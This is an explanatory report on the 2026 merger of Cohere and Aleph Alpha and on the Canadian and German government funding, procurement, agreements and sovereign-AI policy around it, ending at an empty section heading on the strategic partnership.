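# Canadian and German government backing for the merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha

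## The two companies and the ways a government can back a merger

On 16 September 2026 the Canadian artificial intelligence (AI) company Cohere signed an agreement to merge with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, announced the signing at ALL IN, Canada's annual AI conference in Montréal. The merged company is to keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Riehl (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the deal still needed regulatory approval and would likely close later that year. The governments of Canada and Germany announced an AI alliance at the conference the same day, which AFP covered in *Canadá e Alemanha se aliam por uma IA "a serviço da população"* (2026).

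The merger is a contract between private companies, while the alliance is an arrangement between governments to cooperate, though press reports often combine the two announcements. The news site Claw Times reported that the two countries had launched a "Sovereign Technology Alliance" earlier in 2026. Canada had also been putting public money into Cohere well before the merger announcement.

### Cohere

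Former Google researchers, including Gomez, founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. It builds large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, summarise and answer questions. According to The Logic, a Canadian business publication, few firms anywhere develop such models themselves. Cohere's main models are called Command, and *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) also lists smaller ones for search, translation and reading documents. Businesses and government agencies pay for access to the models or for North, a workplace program that lets employees set up AI agents to do tasks for them.

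Customers can use any of this without sending their data to Cohere. On its website, Cohere offers "private deployments", which run either on the customer's own machines or in a sealed-off part of a rented cloud. Much of the political interest in the company comes from this option.

Cohere had 450 employees when it raised US$500 million in August 2025, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation*. Cohere expects the merged company to employ more than 1,000 people. About 300 of them probably come from Aleph Alpha, which would mean Cohere has grown to about 700.

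Most reports give Cohere's 2025 revenue as US$240 million. The figure comes from an investor memo that the broadcaster CNBC obtained and Cohere declined to comment on, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*. It is annual recurring revenue, which is what the contracts running at a given moment would bring in over a full year. Deutscher calls it simply revenue, but the difference is large for a fast-growing company. CNBC also reported that Cohere grew more than 50% per quarter throughout 2025, and at that pace it would have earned only about half of the US$240 million during the year.

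The latest numbers date from late October 2026. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reported Cohere's statement that its recurring revenue had grown by more than 165% in the year to the end of September and that it had 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year before. Combined with the CNBC figures, that growth suggests recurring revenue of around US$400 million, though this is a rough inference from two sets of percentages.

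Dina gives two valuations for the company. Bloomberg's figure of US$20.5 billion excludes the money from Cohere's current share sale, the Series E. Cohere's own figure of C$35.7 billion, or about US$25.5 billion, includes up to US$5 billion from that sale, which accounts for the difference. Investors had valued the company at about US$7 billion a year earlier.

### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha was also founded in 2019. It is based in Heidelberg, with an office in Berlin, and for some years many Germans saw it as the country's answer to OpenAI. In late 2023 it announced a funding round of more than US$500 million from backers that included SAP, Bosch's venture arm and Schwarz Group, the private retail group that owns Lidl. The news site The Decoder pointed out that this sum included research, business and licensing commitments as well as share purchases. Deutscher puts the company's actual venture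 funding at about US$126 million.

That was not much for competing with American laboratories, and in mid-2024 Aleph Alpha gave up building large general-purpose models and turned to software that helps organisations use AI. Its main product is PhariaAI, which Aleph Alpha (2025) describes as an operating system for "sovereign, customizable generative AI applications". Clients use it to build and run their own chatbots and other tools. The company still does research and makes small language models for specialised uses. By the time of the merger talks it worked mainly for public authorities, which for regulatory reasons cannot simply adopt American AI, according to heise online's *A political marriage?*. Founder Jonas Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in October 2025. In January 2026 Aleph Alpha was planning to cut 50 of its 350 jobs.

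Because German law requires it to file accounts, Aleph Alpha's finances are easier to follow than Cohere's. Aleph Alpha's *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, the group's balance sheet and income statement, contains these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €31.0 million | €41.5 million |
| Wages and social costs | €13.0 million | €32.0 million |
| Net loss | €2.1 million | €34.1 million |
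| Cash at the end of the year | €92.8 million | €67.8 million |

Revenue rose by a third, but staff costs more than doubled. The 2024 result had also benefited from €9.5 million of other operating income, which fell to almost nothing in 2025. Aleph Alpha's cash would have lasted more than two years at the 2025 rate of decline, but the company was small and its losses were growing.

Cohere is the senior partner. Its shareholders are to receive around 90% of the merged company, according to a report in the German daily Handelsblatt cited by Reuters (Mukherjee and Ersen, 2026). Aleph Alpha's revenue of €41.5 million (about US$48 million) is perhaps two-fifths of Cohere's 2025 revenue on the estimate above, so a split based on revenue alone would give Cohere's shareholders less. Their larger share probably reflects Cohere's growth, since its recurring revenue grew about fivefold that year.

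### What sovereign AI means

Both companies sell what they call sovereign AI. In its full sense, the term means AI whose data, computers and supplier all stay under the control and law of the country or organisation that uses it. Sellers often use it more loosely, for any service that keeps data in the customer's country. If a German ministry used a language model to summarise confidential case files, for example, keeping the files in Germany would not by itself put the model's supplier under German control or law.

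If a ministry sends files to an American supplier for processing on the supplier's servers, US authorities can compel the supplier to hand them over. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, a provider within US jurisdiction must produce data in its possession or control when it receives a valid warrant, wherever its servers are. The supplier can challenge the warrant in court, and European data protection law may forbid it to comply, but whether the ministry's files stay confidential then depends on how an American company resolves a conflict between two legal systems.

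If the ministry chooses a Canadian supplier that rents its servers from an American company, Canadian courts can give orders to the supplier, and US authorities can make demands of the American company. Encryption protects stored files as long as the American company does not have the keys. But a model normally has to work on readable text, so the data is exposed during processing unless special hardware prevents the server's owner from reading the memory. US law may also apply to the Canadian supplier itself, because it can extend to foreign firms that do enough business in the United States.

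If the ministry instead runs the supplier's software on its own machines, the supplier never holds the files. Anyone who wants them has to go to the ministry, and in practice only German law can compel a German ministry to hand them over. Remote maintenance is the weak point, because a supplier that can log in to repair a fault may also be able to copy files, and a court could order it to do so.

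In this last arrangement, the supplier's nationality has little effect on who can obtain the data. An American model running on the ministry's own machines, with no outside connection, would keep the files just as safe. Nationality matters for other reasons, such as who decides on prices and updates, and which government could order the supplier to stop serving a customer. Riehl counts Cohere and the French company Mistral as the only leading AI developers outside the United States and China, which makes them attractive to customers who don't want either country's law to govern their provider.

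Cohere's private deployments include both rented clouds and customers' own machines, so a contract with Cohere does not by itself determine how sovereign a deployment is. The company has recognised the problem of who owns the servers, and in April 2026 its finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Reuters that it would commit to working with European infrastructure. The merger would also give German customers a supplier with a headquarters under German law, although Canadian courts would keep jurisdiction over it too.

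### Four kinds of backing

Evan Solomon is Canada's minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, and Karsten Wildberger is Germany's minister for digital affairs. Both were in Berlin in April 2026 when the companies first announced their plan to merge, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. Solomon returned in the autumn for talks on AI sovereignty, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada reported in *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026).

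Their presence at the April announcement was a form of public praise, which is the easiest backing for a government to give. Solomon called the merger "a big moment for Canadian AI" in a statement quoted in BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*. The German digital ministry spoke of high geostrategic and economic value. Such statements are not legally enforceable commitments, but they may still influence investors and customers, who can read them as a hint of future funding or orders.

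Funding commits a government much further, and its form determines what the government gets in return. With a contribution, the government helps pay for a company's project but receives no shares, so it gains nothing directly if the company's value rises. Canada's C$240 million for a Cohere data centre project is a contribution, although BetaKit calls it an investment. With an equity stake, the government buys part of the company, with no guarantee of getting its money back, and gains or loses as the company does. The federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada made this kind of investment in September 2025, when it and a private fund together put US$100 million into Cohere, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). The federal government followed in October 2026 with a commitment of up to C$1.6 billion. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion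 stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) links this commitment to Cohere's promise to stay Canadian.

Aleph Alpha declared in the German parliament's lobby register that it had received no public grants above €10,000 in 2025 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Grants do not include payments for work under public contracts, which matter more for a company that mainly serves public authorities.

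A government can back a merger through procurement, which means buying goods or services for its own use. A signed contract binds the state to pay, and the state gets a working product in return. For a young company, a government order can be worth more than a grant of the same size because it also reassures other buyers. But governments often announce procurement long before they buy anything. In 2025 Canada signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere on using the company's tools across the public service, but such memorandums usually don't commit either side to a purchase. The Decoder reported that Berlin plans to act as an "anchor customer" for the merged company, meaning a large and dependable early buyer, and to give sovereign AI priority in public purchasing. This is a statement of intent until contracts with stated amounts follow. Tendering rules also limit how far a government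 can favour a particular supplier.

Regulatory approval is the only kind of backing the merger legally requires, and it costs the state no money. Competition authorities assess whether a merger would harm customers by reducing competition, and officials reviewing foreign investment assess whether a new foreign owner would endanger security or public order. They are supposed to decide on legal grounds, regardless of what the digital ministers have said publicly. Approval is therefore the kind of backing least like support, because it means only that the authority found no sufficient reason to stop the deal, or that conditions could resolve its concerns, and not that the government wants the merger to succeed.

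### Main events

The right-hand column of the table separates support for the merger from support for Cohere alone and from cooperation between the two governments.

| Date | Event | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cohere starts in Toronto and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg | The companies |
| December 2024 | Canada announces up to C$240 million for Cohere's data centre project | Cohere alone |
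| August 2025 | Canada and Cohere sign a memorandum of understanding on AI tools for the public service | Cohere alone |
| September 2025 | The Business Development Bank of Canada invests in Cohere | Cohere alone |
| Early 2026 | Canada and Germany launch a Sovereign Technology Alliance | The two governments |
| 24 April 2026 | Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce their merger plan in Berlin, with both ministers present | The merger |
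| 16 September 2026 | The companies sign the merger agreement at ALL IN | The merger |
| 16 September 2026 | Canada and Germany announce their alliance on AI at ALL IN | The two governments |
| 29 October 2026 | Canada commits up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere's Series E | Cohere alone |
| 3 November 2026 | Solomon concludes a visit to Berlin on AI sovereignty | The two governments |

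## Canadian public money and agreements for Cohere before the merger, 2024 to early 2026

Canada's support for Cohere began more than a year before the merger plan of April 2026. Most of the money came in one federal contribution for computing power. The federal government later bought small amounts of software from Cohere, and the contracts with published values total about 1% of that contribution. A federal bank also bought shares in the company. Two memorandums of understanding and a minister's promise to make Cohere a "Canadian champion" expressed only intent.

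### The C$240 million contribution

On 6 December 2024 Chrystia Freeland, then Canada's deputy prime minister and finance minister, announced up to C$240 million for Cohere during a visit to the company in Toronto. The government had launched its Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy the day before, setting aside C$2 billion for compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models. Cohere's award was the first under the strategy, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024). Given the timing, officials had presumably settled the main points with the company beforehand.

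The money came from the AI Compute Challenge, the part of the strategy that offers up to C$700 million for new and expanded data centres. Cohere received about a third of that. The strategy also provides up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and a fund of up to C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for compute.

Talks on the details continued until March 2025. By then Freeland had resigned and Mark Carney had become prime minister, but the new government kept the amount. On 20 March the industry minister, Anita Anand, announced the final agreement, which the Government of Canada (2025) described as up to C$240 million toward a C$725 million project. Cohere and private investors were to provide the remaining C$485 million, about two-thirds of the total.

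Ministers called the award an investment both times, but the official register, the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, classes it as a "partially conditionally repayable contribution". Cohere must repay part of the money if certain conditions are met, and in Canadian industrial funding these often depend on the company's later revenue. The contribution therefore lets Canada recover some of its money but gives it no claim on the company's growth. Investors valued Cohere at about US$5.5 billion when Freeland announced the award, and its valuation, counting the new money from the Series E, has more than quadrupled since. In October 2026, the government instead committed up to C$1.6 billion for an equity stake so that Canada would "share in the company's success", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign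 AI* (2026).

### From the government to CoreWeave

The C$725 million is the cost of Cohere's project to buy compute at the data centre, as *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere's $725M Canadian AI compute plan* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported. Some accounts, including Unpublished's *Cohere Is Canada's Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?* (2025), treat it as the price of the data centre itself, which is a multibillion-dollar project of CoreWeave, a cloud computing company from New Jersey. Neither of the government's news releases mentions CoreWeave, although *Cohere to help build multibillion-dollar AI data centre in Canada* (Look, 2024) identified it as the builder on the day of Freeland's announcement.

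The government pays Cohere, which adds its own money and buys computing power from CoreWeave. CoreWeave builds and operates the site in Cambridge, Ontario, west of Toronto. It rents the building from the American developer Related Digital, according to Baxtel's *CoreWeave*, an entry in a directory of data centres. Gomez said the chips would come from Nvidia, which has invested in both Cohere and CoreWeave. Much of the federal money therefore probably goes to American companies, though the machines it helps pay for are in Canada.

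Cohere is the data centre's anchor tenant, the large first customer whose commitment makes it worth building by reducing the risk that it will stand half empty. The C$240 million public contribution lets Cohere commit to buying more processing power than it could otherwise afford, and other companies can also rent processing power there. Freeland argued on this basis that the public money was bringing in a multibillion-dollar private investment.

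Until then, Cohere had trained its models outside Canada, partly on Google's infrastructure in the United States. Its co-founder Nick Frosst told The Logic that the company could not get the compute it needed in Canada. The new site was due to open in 2025, and Baxtel lists it as operational and built in 2025.

Some Canadian data centre operators objected that Ottawa was helping to pay for an American competitor's expansion. Frosst replied that Cohere had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process. A senior government official, whom Hemmadi did not name, said the choice had been up to Cohere and the deal also brought foreign investment to Canada. The official expected the deal to be a one-off, with later awards more likely to go to projects using compute from Canadian firms.

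The same official argued that Cohere was the only Canadian AI company large enough to justify a new data centre on its own. If so, CoreWeave might have built one without the subsidy. The C$240 million made a difference only if Cohere would otherwise have kept renting in the United States. This is plausible, since Cohere had been doing that, but hard to prove.

The essay *Canada's AI Moat Is a Mirage* points out that the US CLOUD Act covers CoreWeave as an American company, even when its servers are in Ontario. Because CoreWeave operates the Cambridge site, the site does not meet the full definition of sovereign AI. Yet the government expects the project to reduce "reliance on foreign infrastructure", according to *Strategic Response Fund*, a public statement by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada on the project's environmental effects.

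This matters more if Cohere runs its models for customers at the site, which would send their data through CoreWeave's machines, than if it only trains models there. Gomez said in March 2025 that the project would help meet "data sovereignty needs", particularly in highly regulated industries, where customers have the most reason to care who operates the servers.

The government seems to have cared at least as much about keeping Cohere in Canada as about who owned the servers. In the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024), Freeland told the company's staff that she wanted conditions "that keep you here at home". The unnamed official told Hemmadi that moving some of the training to Canada would tie Cohere more closely to the Canadian market.

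### Two memorandums of understanding

Cohere signed its first memorandum with the Carney government in June 2025, when Gomez met Carney and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in Ottawa. The United Kingdom signed its own memorandum with Cohere at the same time. The Canadian memorandum covered AI in government operations, research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Cohere's plans for data centres in Canada. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reported that neither the company nor the prime minister's office had answered a question about money by publication.

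The second memorandum, dated 19 August 2025, dealt more directly with the public service. AI minister Evan Solomon and procurement minister Joël Lightbound signed it. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) gives its two aims as exploring where departments could use AI and building up Canada's ability to use and export the technology.

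The agreement did not oblige the government to buy anything. Solomon's press secretary, Sofia Ouslis, confirmed in BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* that no contracts had yet come out of it. She wrote that even a non-binding agreement could help Cohere, because a Canadian product gains credibility abroad when foreign buyers see that the Canadian government is considering it. Ottawa later signed a similar memorandum with Coveo, a Montréal company whose technology improves chatbots' answers.

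Cohere tried to turn the memorandum into sales. By mid-September 2025, its representatives had contacted federal officials 45 times that year, including 14 times about procurement (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere is going big in Ottawa as government attempts major AI push*). The company was also hiring engineers in Ottawa to build tools for public-sector clients. Gomez had said in July that the public sector was "not a huge piece of our business at present".

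### What federal departments bought

The earliest known purchase, a contract between Cohere and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's cyber intelligence agency, predates the C$240 million. A briefing note dated 1 October 2024, written for the then prime minister, Justin Trudeau, mentioned the contract. Hemmadi (2025) obtained the note through an access to information request and reported on it in *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal*. The agency refuses to discuss the contract, citing national security.

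The other known contracts are civilian, and their values are public:

| Buyer | What it bought | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Security Establishment | Undisclosed | In force by October 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Shared Services Canada | Command A model for CANChat | November 2025 to November 2026 | C$339,000 |
| Shared Services Canada | Software licences | March 2026 to March 2027 | C$1,356,000 |
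| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | North, for up to 1,400 users | March 2026 to March 2027 | C$949,200 or C$965,790 |

Shared Services Canada is the federal IT department, and CANChat is the government's own chatbot, similar to ChatGPT. Public servants use it to draft documents, do research and analyse data. *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere's tech for its internal AI assistant* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that about 11,500 employees in 20 departments had signed up by February 2026. Cohere's model for CANChat runs on government-approved machines in Canada. A spokesperson for the department called this a "sovereign, made-in-Canada AI capability", but CANChat users can also choose American models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

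According to the Government of Canada's *Contract Details*, the first CANChat licence covered one running copy of Command A for a flat fee. The department expected to need more copies as users joined. A second licence, also listed in *Contract Details*, costs exactly four times as much, so it may cover four copies.

The innovation department's purchase of North led to the first large deployment since the August memorandum, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department*. Neither side gave a price at the time, but two official records do. CanadaBuys' award notice, *PR22111*, lists C$965,790, and a disclosure record in the Government of Canada's *Contract Details* lists C$949,200. They almost certainly describe the same purchase with different sales taxes, because a price of C$840,000 gives exactly the lower figure with Ontario's 13% tax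 and exactly the higher one with Quebec's combined rate of 14.975%. For 1,400 users, that price is C$600 per user per year before tax.

The three civilian contracts together are worth about C$2.65 million, less than 1% of Cohere's annual recurring revenue at the end of 2025. Shared Services Canada alone planned to spend C$2.17 billion on federal IT operations in the 2025–26 fiscal year.

The government awarded all three without competition. The usual recorded reason is "exclusive rights", meaning that only Cohere can license its software. This would be true of almost any company's product, so it does not show that officials compared Cohere with its rivals and found it better. Shared Services Canada had run a separate process to approve suppliers of AI productivity tools. Its first list included IBM and Microsoft but not Cohere, and the department planned to reopen the process in spring 2026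 so that Cohere and others could qualify.

It is hard to tell how much the August memorandum contributed to these sales, and some might well have happened without it. Solomon told The Logic in December 2025 that such agreements "are leading toward contracts", and both the CANChat and North contracts came after the memorandum. But the innovation department had hosted a full-day demonstration of North in May 2025, three months before the memorandum, and was already using an older Cohere model in ParlBrief, a tool that transcribes and summarises parliamentary committee meetings.

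Future purchases may involve Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency meant to speed up government adoption of AI and use federal buying power to support Canadian technology companies. Carney chose Patrick Pichette to lead it in September 2026. Pichette had been on Cohere's board, and his investment firm, Inovia Capital, backs the company. In November 2025 he had urged Ottawa to declare Cohere a national champion. A year later he told members of parliament that he had cut his ties with the company and would leave decisions involving it to the agency's chief operating officer, according to *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026).

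### The federal bank's shares and the "Canadian champion"

The federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada became a shareholder in Cohere on 24 September 2025. The bank and the investment firm Nexxus Capital Management together invested US$100 million at a valuation of about US$7 billion, which would give them a combined stake of about 1.4%, with the bank holding only part of that. In BetaKit's *Cohere's valuation hits $7 billion USD following $100-million round extension* (2025), Geneviève Bouthillier, an executive at the bank's investment arm, justified the investment by the productivity gains that generative AI could bring to Canadian businesses.

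Export Development Canada, the federal export credit agency, backed Cohere before the bank did. It was already among the company's backers in March 2025, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*, as was PSP Investments, which manages the pensions of federal employees. PSP's shareholding is weak evidence of government policy, however, because a pension manager has to seek good returns for its members.

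Industry minister Mélanie Joly was much more explicit about policy. Closing the ALL IN conference the day after the bank's investment, she said, "We will build Cohere and we will make it a Canadian champion," and gave economic growth as her reason. Soltys (2025) was sceptical, writing that governments are "generally bad at picking winners".

The promise came with no money or legal obligation, and "champion" is not an official status. Joly also applied the idea well beyond AI. *Feds seek more 'Canadian champion' companies to boost global influence* (Reevely, 2025) reports that her examples in an October 2025 speech also included the flight-simulator maker CAE and Maple Leaf Foods. By April 2026 she was telling German officials and businesses that she wanted to "build a national champion", according to The Logic (2026). Cohere was then in talks with Aleph Alpha, and Joly suggested that like-minded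 countries could form a "trading bloc" in AI.

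## The merger plan and the Canada–Germany agreements, up to August 2026

Canada and Germany had already signed a declaration on AI when Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their merger plan on 24 April 2026. Ministers from both countries appeared with the companies' executives that day and promised to keep supporting the combined firm. The governments' announcements of their own agreements, however, include no funding for the merger and do not mention either company. Berlin seems to have encouraged the deal and pressed for conditions, but the evidence that either government arranged it is much weaker.

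### The plan of April 2026

The German business daily Handelsblatt first reported the merger talks on 9 April, citing government and industry sources. The talks had begun early in the year and were well advanced, according to the summary in *Canada’s Cohere, Germany’s Aleph Alpha in merger talks, Handelsblatt reports* (Burger, Knolle and colleagues, 2026). Neither company confirmed this. Aleph Alpha told Reuters that it had its own independent strategy, while Cohere said it was always evaluating opportunities. Wildberger told Handelsblatt that if leading AI companies from the two countries joined forces, it "would send a very strong signal".

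Members of a Canadian parliamentary committee asked about the reports. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, responded that the company would "always remain headquartered" in Canada.

Two weeks after the leak, Gomez presented the plan at a press conference in Berlin with Samuel Weinbach, a co-founder of Aleph Alpha, and Rolf Schumann, who co-leads Schwarz Group's digital division. Solomon and Wildberger also took part. The companies' statement, Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026), describes a "plan to join forces" that still needed approval from shareholders and authorities. The companies did not sign a merger agreement for almost five more months. In late August the German news service Tagesspiegel Background reported that they would soon finalise the deal, according to *Bericht* (2026), a news item on a German finance site.

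Both ministers presented the plan as a way to depend less on the United States. Wildberger said Germany needed "a different path" through partnerships and was open to more of them (Mukherjee, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026, *Canadian AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*). Solomon told The Logic that a larger Cohere would give customers an alternative to "either a hyperscaler or hegemon". Hyperscalers are the giant, mostly American cloud companies. The hegemon in this phrase, which Carney had used in a speech at Davos, is China.

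*Cohere's Aleph Alpha deal sets the stage* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that both governments also promised that day to continue supporting the combined firm, but gives no amounts. Solomon told the press conference that Canada takes care of its champions, for example with government contracts. By the end of April he was praising the deal in Ottawa with the words *'It fits our sovereignty'*, which The Wire Report (2026) used as its headline.

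The companies did not disclose a price. The valuation of about US$20 billion for the combined firm comes from the Financial Times, as Riehl noted. If Cohere's shareholders receive 90% of the company, as Handelsblatt reported, their stake would be worth about US$18 billion and the stake of Aleph Alpha's shareholders about US$2 billion. osna.fm's *Aleph Alpha Joins Cohere to Challenge US Tech Giants* reported that the split was meant to match the companies' revenues. But revenue alone would have given Aleph Alpha's shareholders more than 10%.

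Investors had valued Cohere at US$7 billion in September 2025. Some may expect the merger to unlock significant growth, as Deutscher infers from the rise to US$20 billion, but Aleph Alpha accounts for only a tenth of that total, and Cohere had been growing very fast on its own. The US$20 billion was also an estimate of what investors would pay, since Cohere had not yet closed its Series E funding round.

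### Schwarz Group's €500 million

The new money in the April announcement came from Schwarz Group, a private company, so its pledge is not German government support. The group committed €500 million in "structured financing" and said it intended to lead Cohere's Series E. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms for the investors who join later. The figures of US$600 million, US$573 million and C$800 million in some reports are conversions of the same sum.

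Structured financing is a loose term for funding more complicated than a plain purchase of shares, such as funding that includes loans or arrives in stages. The companies did not explain what they meant by it. Futurum Group's analyst note *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha* describes the pledge as a mixture of equity and research funding. If the whole pledge went to shares at a valuation of US$20 billion, it would buy roughly 3% of the company.

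Schwarz had interests on both sides of the deal. According to heise online, it was already Aleph Alpha's major shareholder, sat on its supervisory board, and had bought Bosch's shares in January 2026 to gain more influence. A merger would turn its holding in a small, loss-making company into shares of a larger one, which would also sell a service on Schwarz's cloud. The deal would probably not have happened without Schwarz's digital division, according to *AI Collaboration*, heise online's report from the Berlin press conference.

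### Merger or acquisition

Gomez called the deal a merger in Berlin, and the companies referred to a "combined entity". But a source familiar with the deal told BetaKit in April that Cohere, as the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. Reuters also reported that Cohere had "agreed to buy" it.

Both descriptions can be accurate. When companies combine by exchanging shares, the owners of the smaller company typically trade their shares for new ones in the larger company. Executives can call this a merger because both groups of owners then hold shares in the same company. But international accounting rules require one side to count as the acquirer, usually the side whose owners end up with most of the votes. That would be Cohere, since its owners would get about 90% of the shares.

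The companies have not explained why they call the deal a merger, but they have commercial reasons to do so. Aleph Alpha sells mainly to German public authorities, and Gomez named access to European authorities as one attraction of the deal. Those customers may be more comfortable with a supplier that has merged with a Canadian partner than with one bought by a foreign company. Calling the deal a merger also makes it easier for Wildberger to defend, since many Germans once saw Aleph Alpha as their answer to OpenAI.

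The investment newsletter hightechinvesting, in *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, rejected the companies' description of the deal and called it a takeover in economic terms. It argued that Cohere contributes the larger platform, stronger financing and control, while Aleph Alpha mainly contributes credibility in Europe and relationships with public-sector customers.

The difference matters most to the German government if the company's interests later conflict with Germany's. For example, if Cohere wanted to save money by moving research from Heidelberg to Toronto, the German owners could probably block the move in a merger of equals. Aleph Alpha's former owners, with about 10% of the shares, could not block it by voting unless the merger contract gave them special rights. The German government would have to rely on promises or on its influence as a customer.

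Handelsblatt's sources said that Berlin had tried to obtain such promises. According to heise online's account of the report, the government pushed for some development work to take place in Germany. It also wanted the merged company to use data centres and clouds that were subject to European law and that other countries could not access. At the press conference, Gomez promised that Aleph Alpha's workforce would grow as part of Cohere. The participants also gave assurances that the company would consider European wishes on sovereignty, but heise online noted that there were no standardised rules for this.

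In April, reports conflicted on where the headquarters would be. Handelsblatt had reported plans for headquarters in both countries, but heise online wrote after the press conference that they would remain in Toronto. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push* (Hemmadi, 2026) also placed them in Canada and reported Cohere's statement that it would stay Canadian-owned. Wildberger joked that the company had "German-Canadian citizenship". By September, the plan was to have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, which gives Germany a more visible role but does not change who owns the company.

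European law could make ownership matter more. When the companies announced their plan, the EU was preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act, which could set criteria for suppliers to public administrations and critical services. A Canadian-owned Cohere could easily pass a test based on where it keeps data and who can access it, but might fail one that required European ownership.

Still, an independent Aleph Alpha may not have been a realistic alternative. The company was losing money, had announced no new outside financing since November 2023 and had already cut jobs. If it had continued to shrink, Germany could have kept ownership of the company but lost many of its researchers. Wildberger seems to care more about keeping the work in Germany than about who owns the company. In his official statement, he called the merger a strong signal for the country as an AI hub, according to MLex's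 *Cohere-Aleph Alpha merger ‘strong signal for Germany as an AI hub’* (2026).

### Agreements between the governments

The governments had begun to formalise their cooperation on AI in December 2025. The table lists the agreements on AI and digital policy up to August 2026, based on the official announcements. None of these announcements mentions Cohere or Aleph Alpha.

| Date and place | Agreement | Who signed or announced it | AI content | Money and deadlines |
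|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025, Montréal | Canada–Germany Digital Alliance | Solomon and Wildberger | AI as one of several areas of cooperation, with a declaration to follow | No sum for AI; declaration due "in the coming months" |
| 14 February 2026, Munich | Joint Declaration of Intent on Artificial Intelligence | Solomon and Wildberger | Compute, research, commercialisation and talent | No sum or deadline |
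| 14 February 2026, Munich | Sovereign Technology Alliance | Solomon and Wildberger | Work with trusted partners on sovereign AI | No sum or deadline |
| 7 July 2026, Ankara | Start of talks on a Strategic Partnership Agreement | Carney and Merz | AI as part of one of five areas | No sum; agreement due by the end of 2026 |

The Digital Alliance and the Sovereign Technology Alliance are separate from the AI alliance that the governments announced at ALL IN in September 2026.

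#### The Digital Alliance

Solomon and Wildberger agreed on the Digital Alliance at a G7 ministers' meeting. It covers AI, digital sovereignty, digital infrastructure, quantum technology and start-ups. The Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger* (2025) lists possible topics for the coming declaration on AI, from building compute to AI safety and the use of AI in industry. The ministers also agreed to assign contacts in their ministries to write a work plan.

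A Government of Canada news release from the same day, *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025), adds two points that fit the later merger. The ministers stressed the importance of "growing commercial champions" able to compete globally and included large language models among the subjects for collaboration.

The most concrete item that day was a joint call for project proposals in quantum technology; there was no equivalent programme for AI. Canada's National Research Council and the German research ministry were to open the quantum call in January 2026.

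#### The February declaration and the Sovereign Technology Alliance

The ministers signed the declaration on AI on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference. Wildberger said it moved the Digital Alliance "from vision to implementation", but the official summary consists mostly of aims, such as expanding secure compute and closing skills gaps. According to heise online's *Bridging the Atlantic*, the two countries also planned to expand data centres together and develop joint investment models for them. These models seem to be the closest the declaration comes to a funding commitment. The report also mentions cooperation on technical standards, defence and semiconductors.

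At the same event the ministers launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a platform for working with other trusted countries to reduce technological dependence. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) does not list any other members or a budget. It names one possible partner under the declaration, LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to work on safe AI. By the time of the event, Cohere and Aleph Alpha had reportedly been negotiating for weeks.

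A joint declaration of intent usually creates no legal duties. The two countries' August 2025 declaration on critical minerals, for example, is "not legally binding and does not create any financial commitment" (Government of Canada, *Joint Declaration of Intent between Canada and Germany on Critical Minerals Cooperation*, 2025). The AI declaration probably has a similar status, although each declaration sets its own terms.

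On 29 June 2026 Carlos Leitão, for Canada, and Stefan Rouenhoff, a parliamentary state secretary at the German economy ministry, signed another declaration, on semiconductors. It deals more with the supply of chips, which AI needs, than with AI itself. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany strengthen industrial partnership to build resilient semiconductor supply chains* (2026) describes the February declaration and the Sovereign Technology Alliance as the steps that put the Digital Alliance into operation.

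#### The strategic partnership

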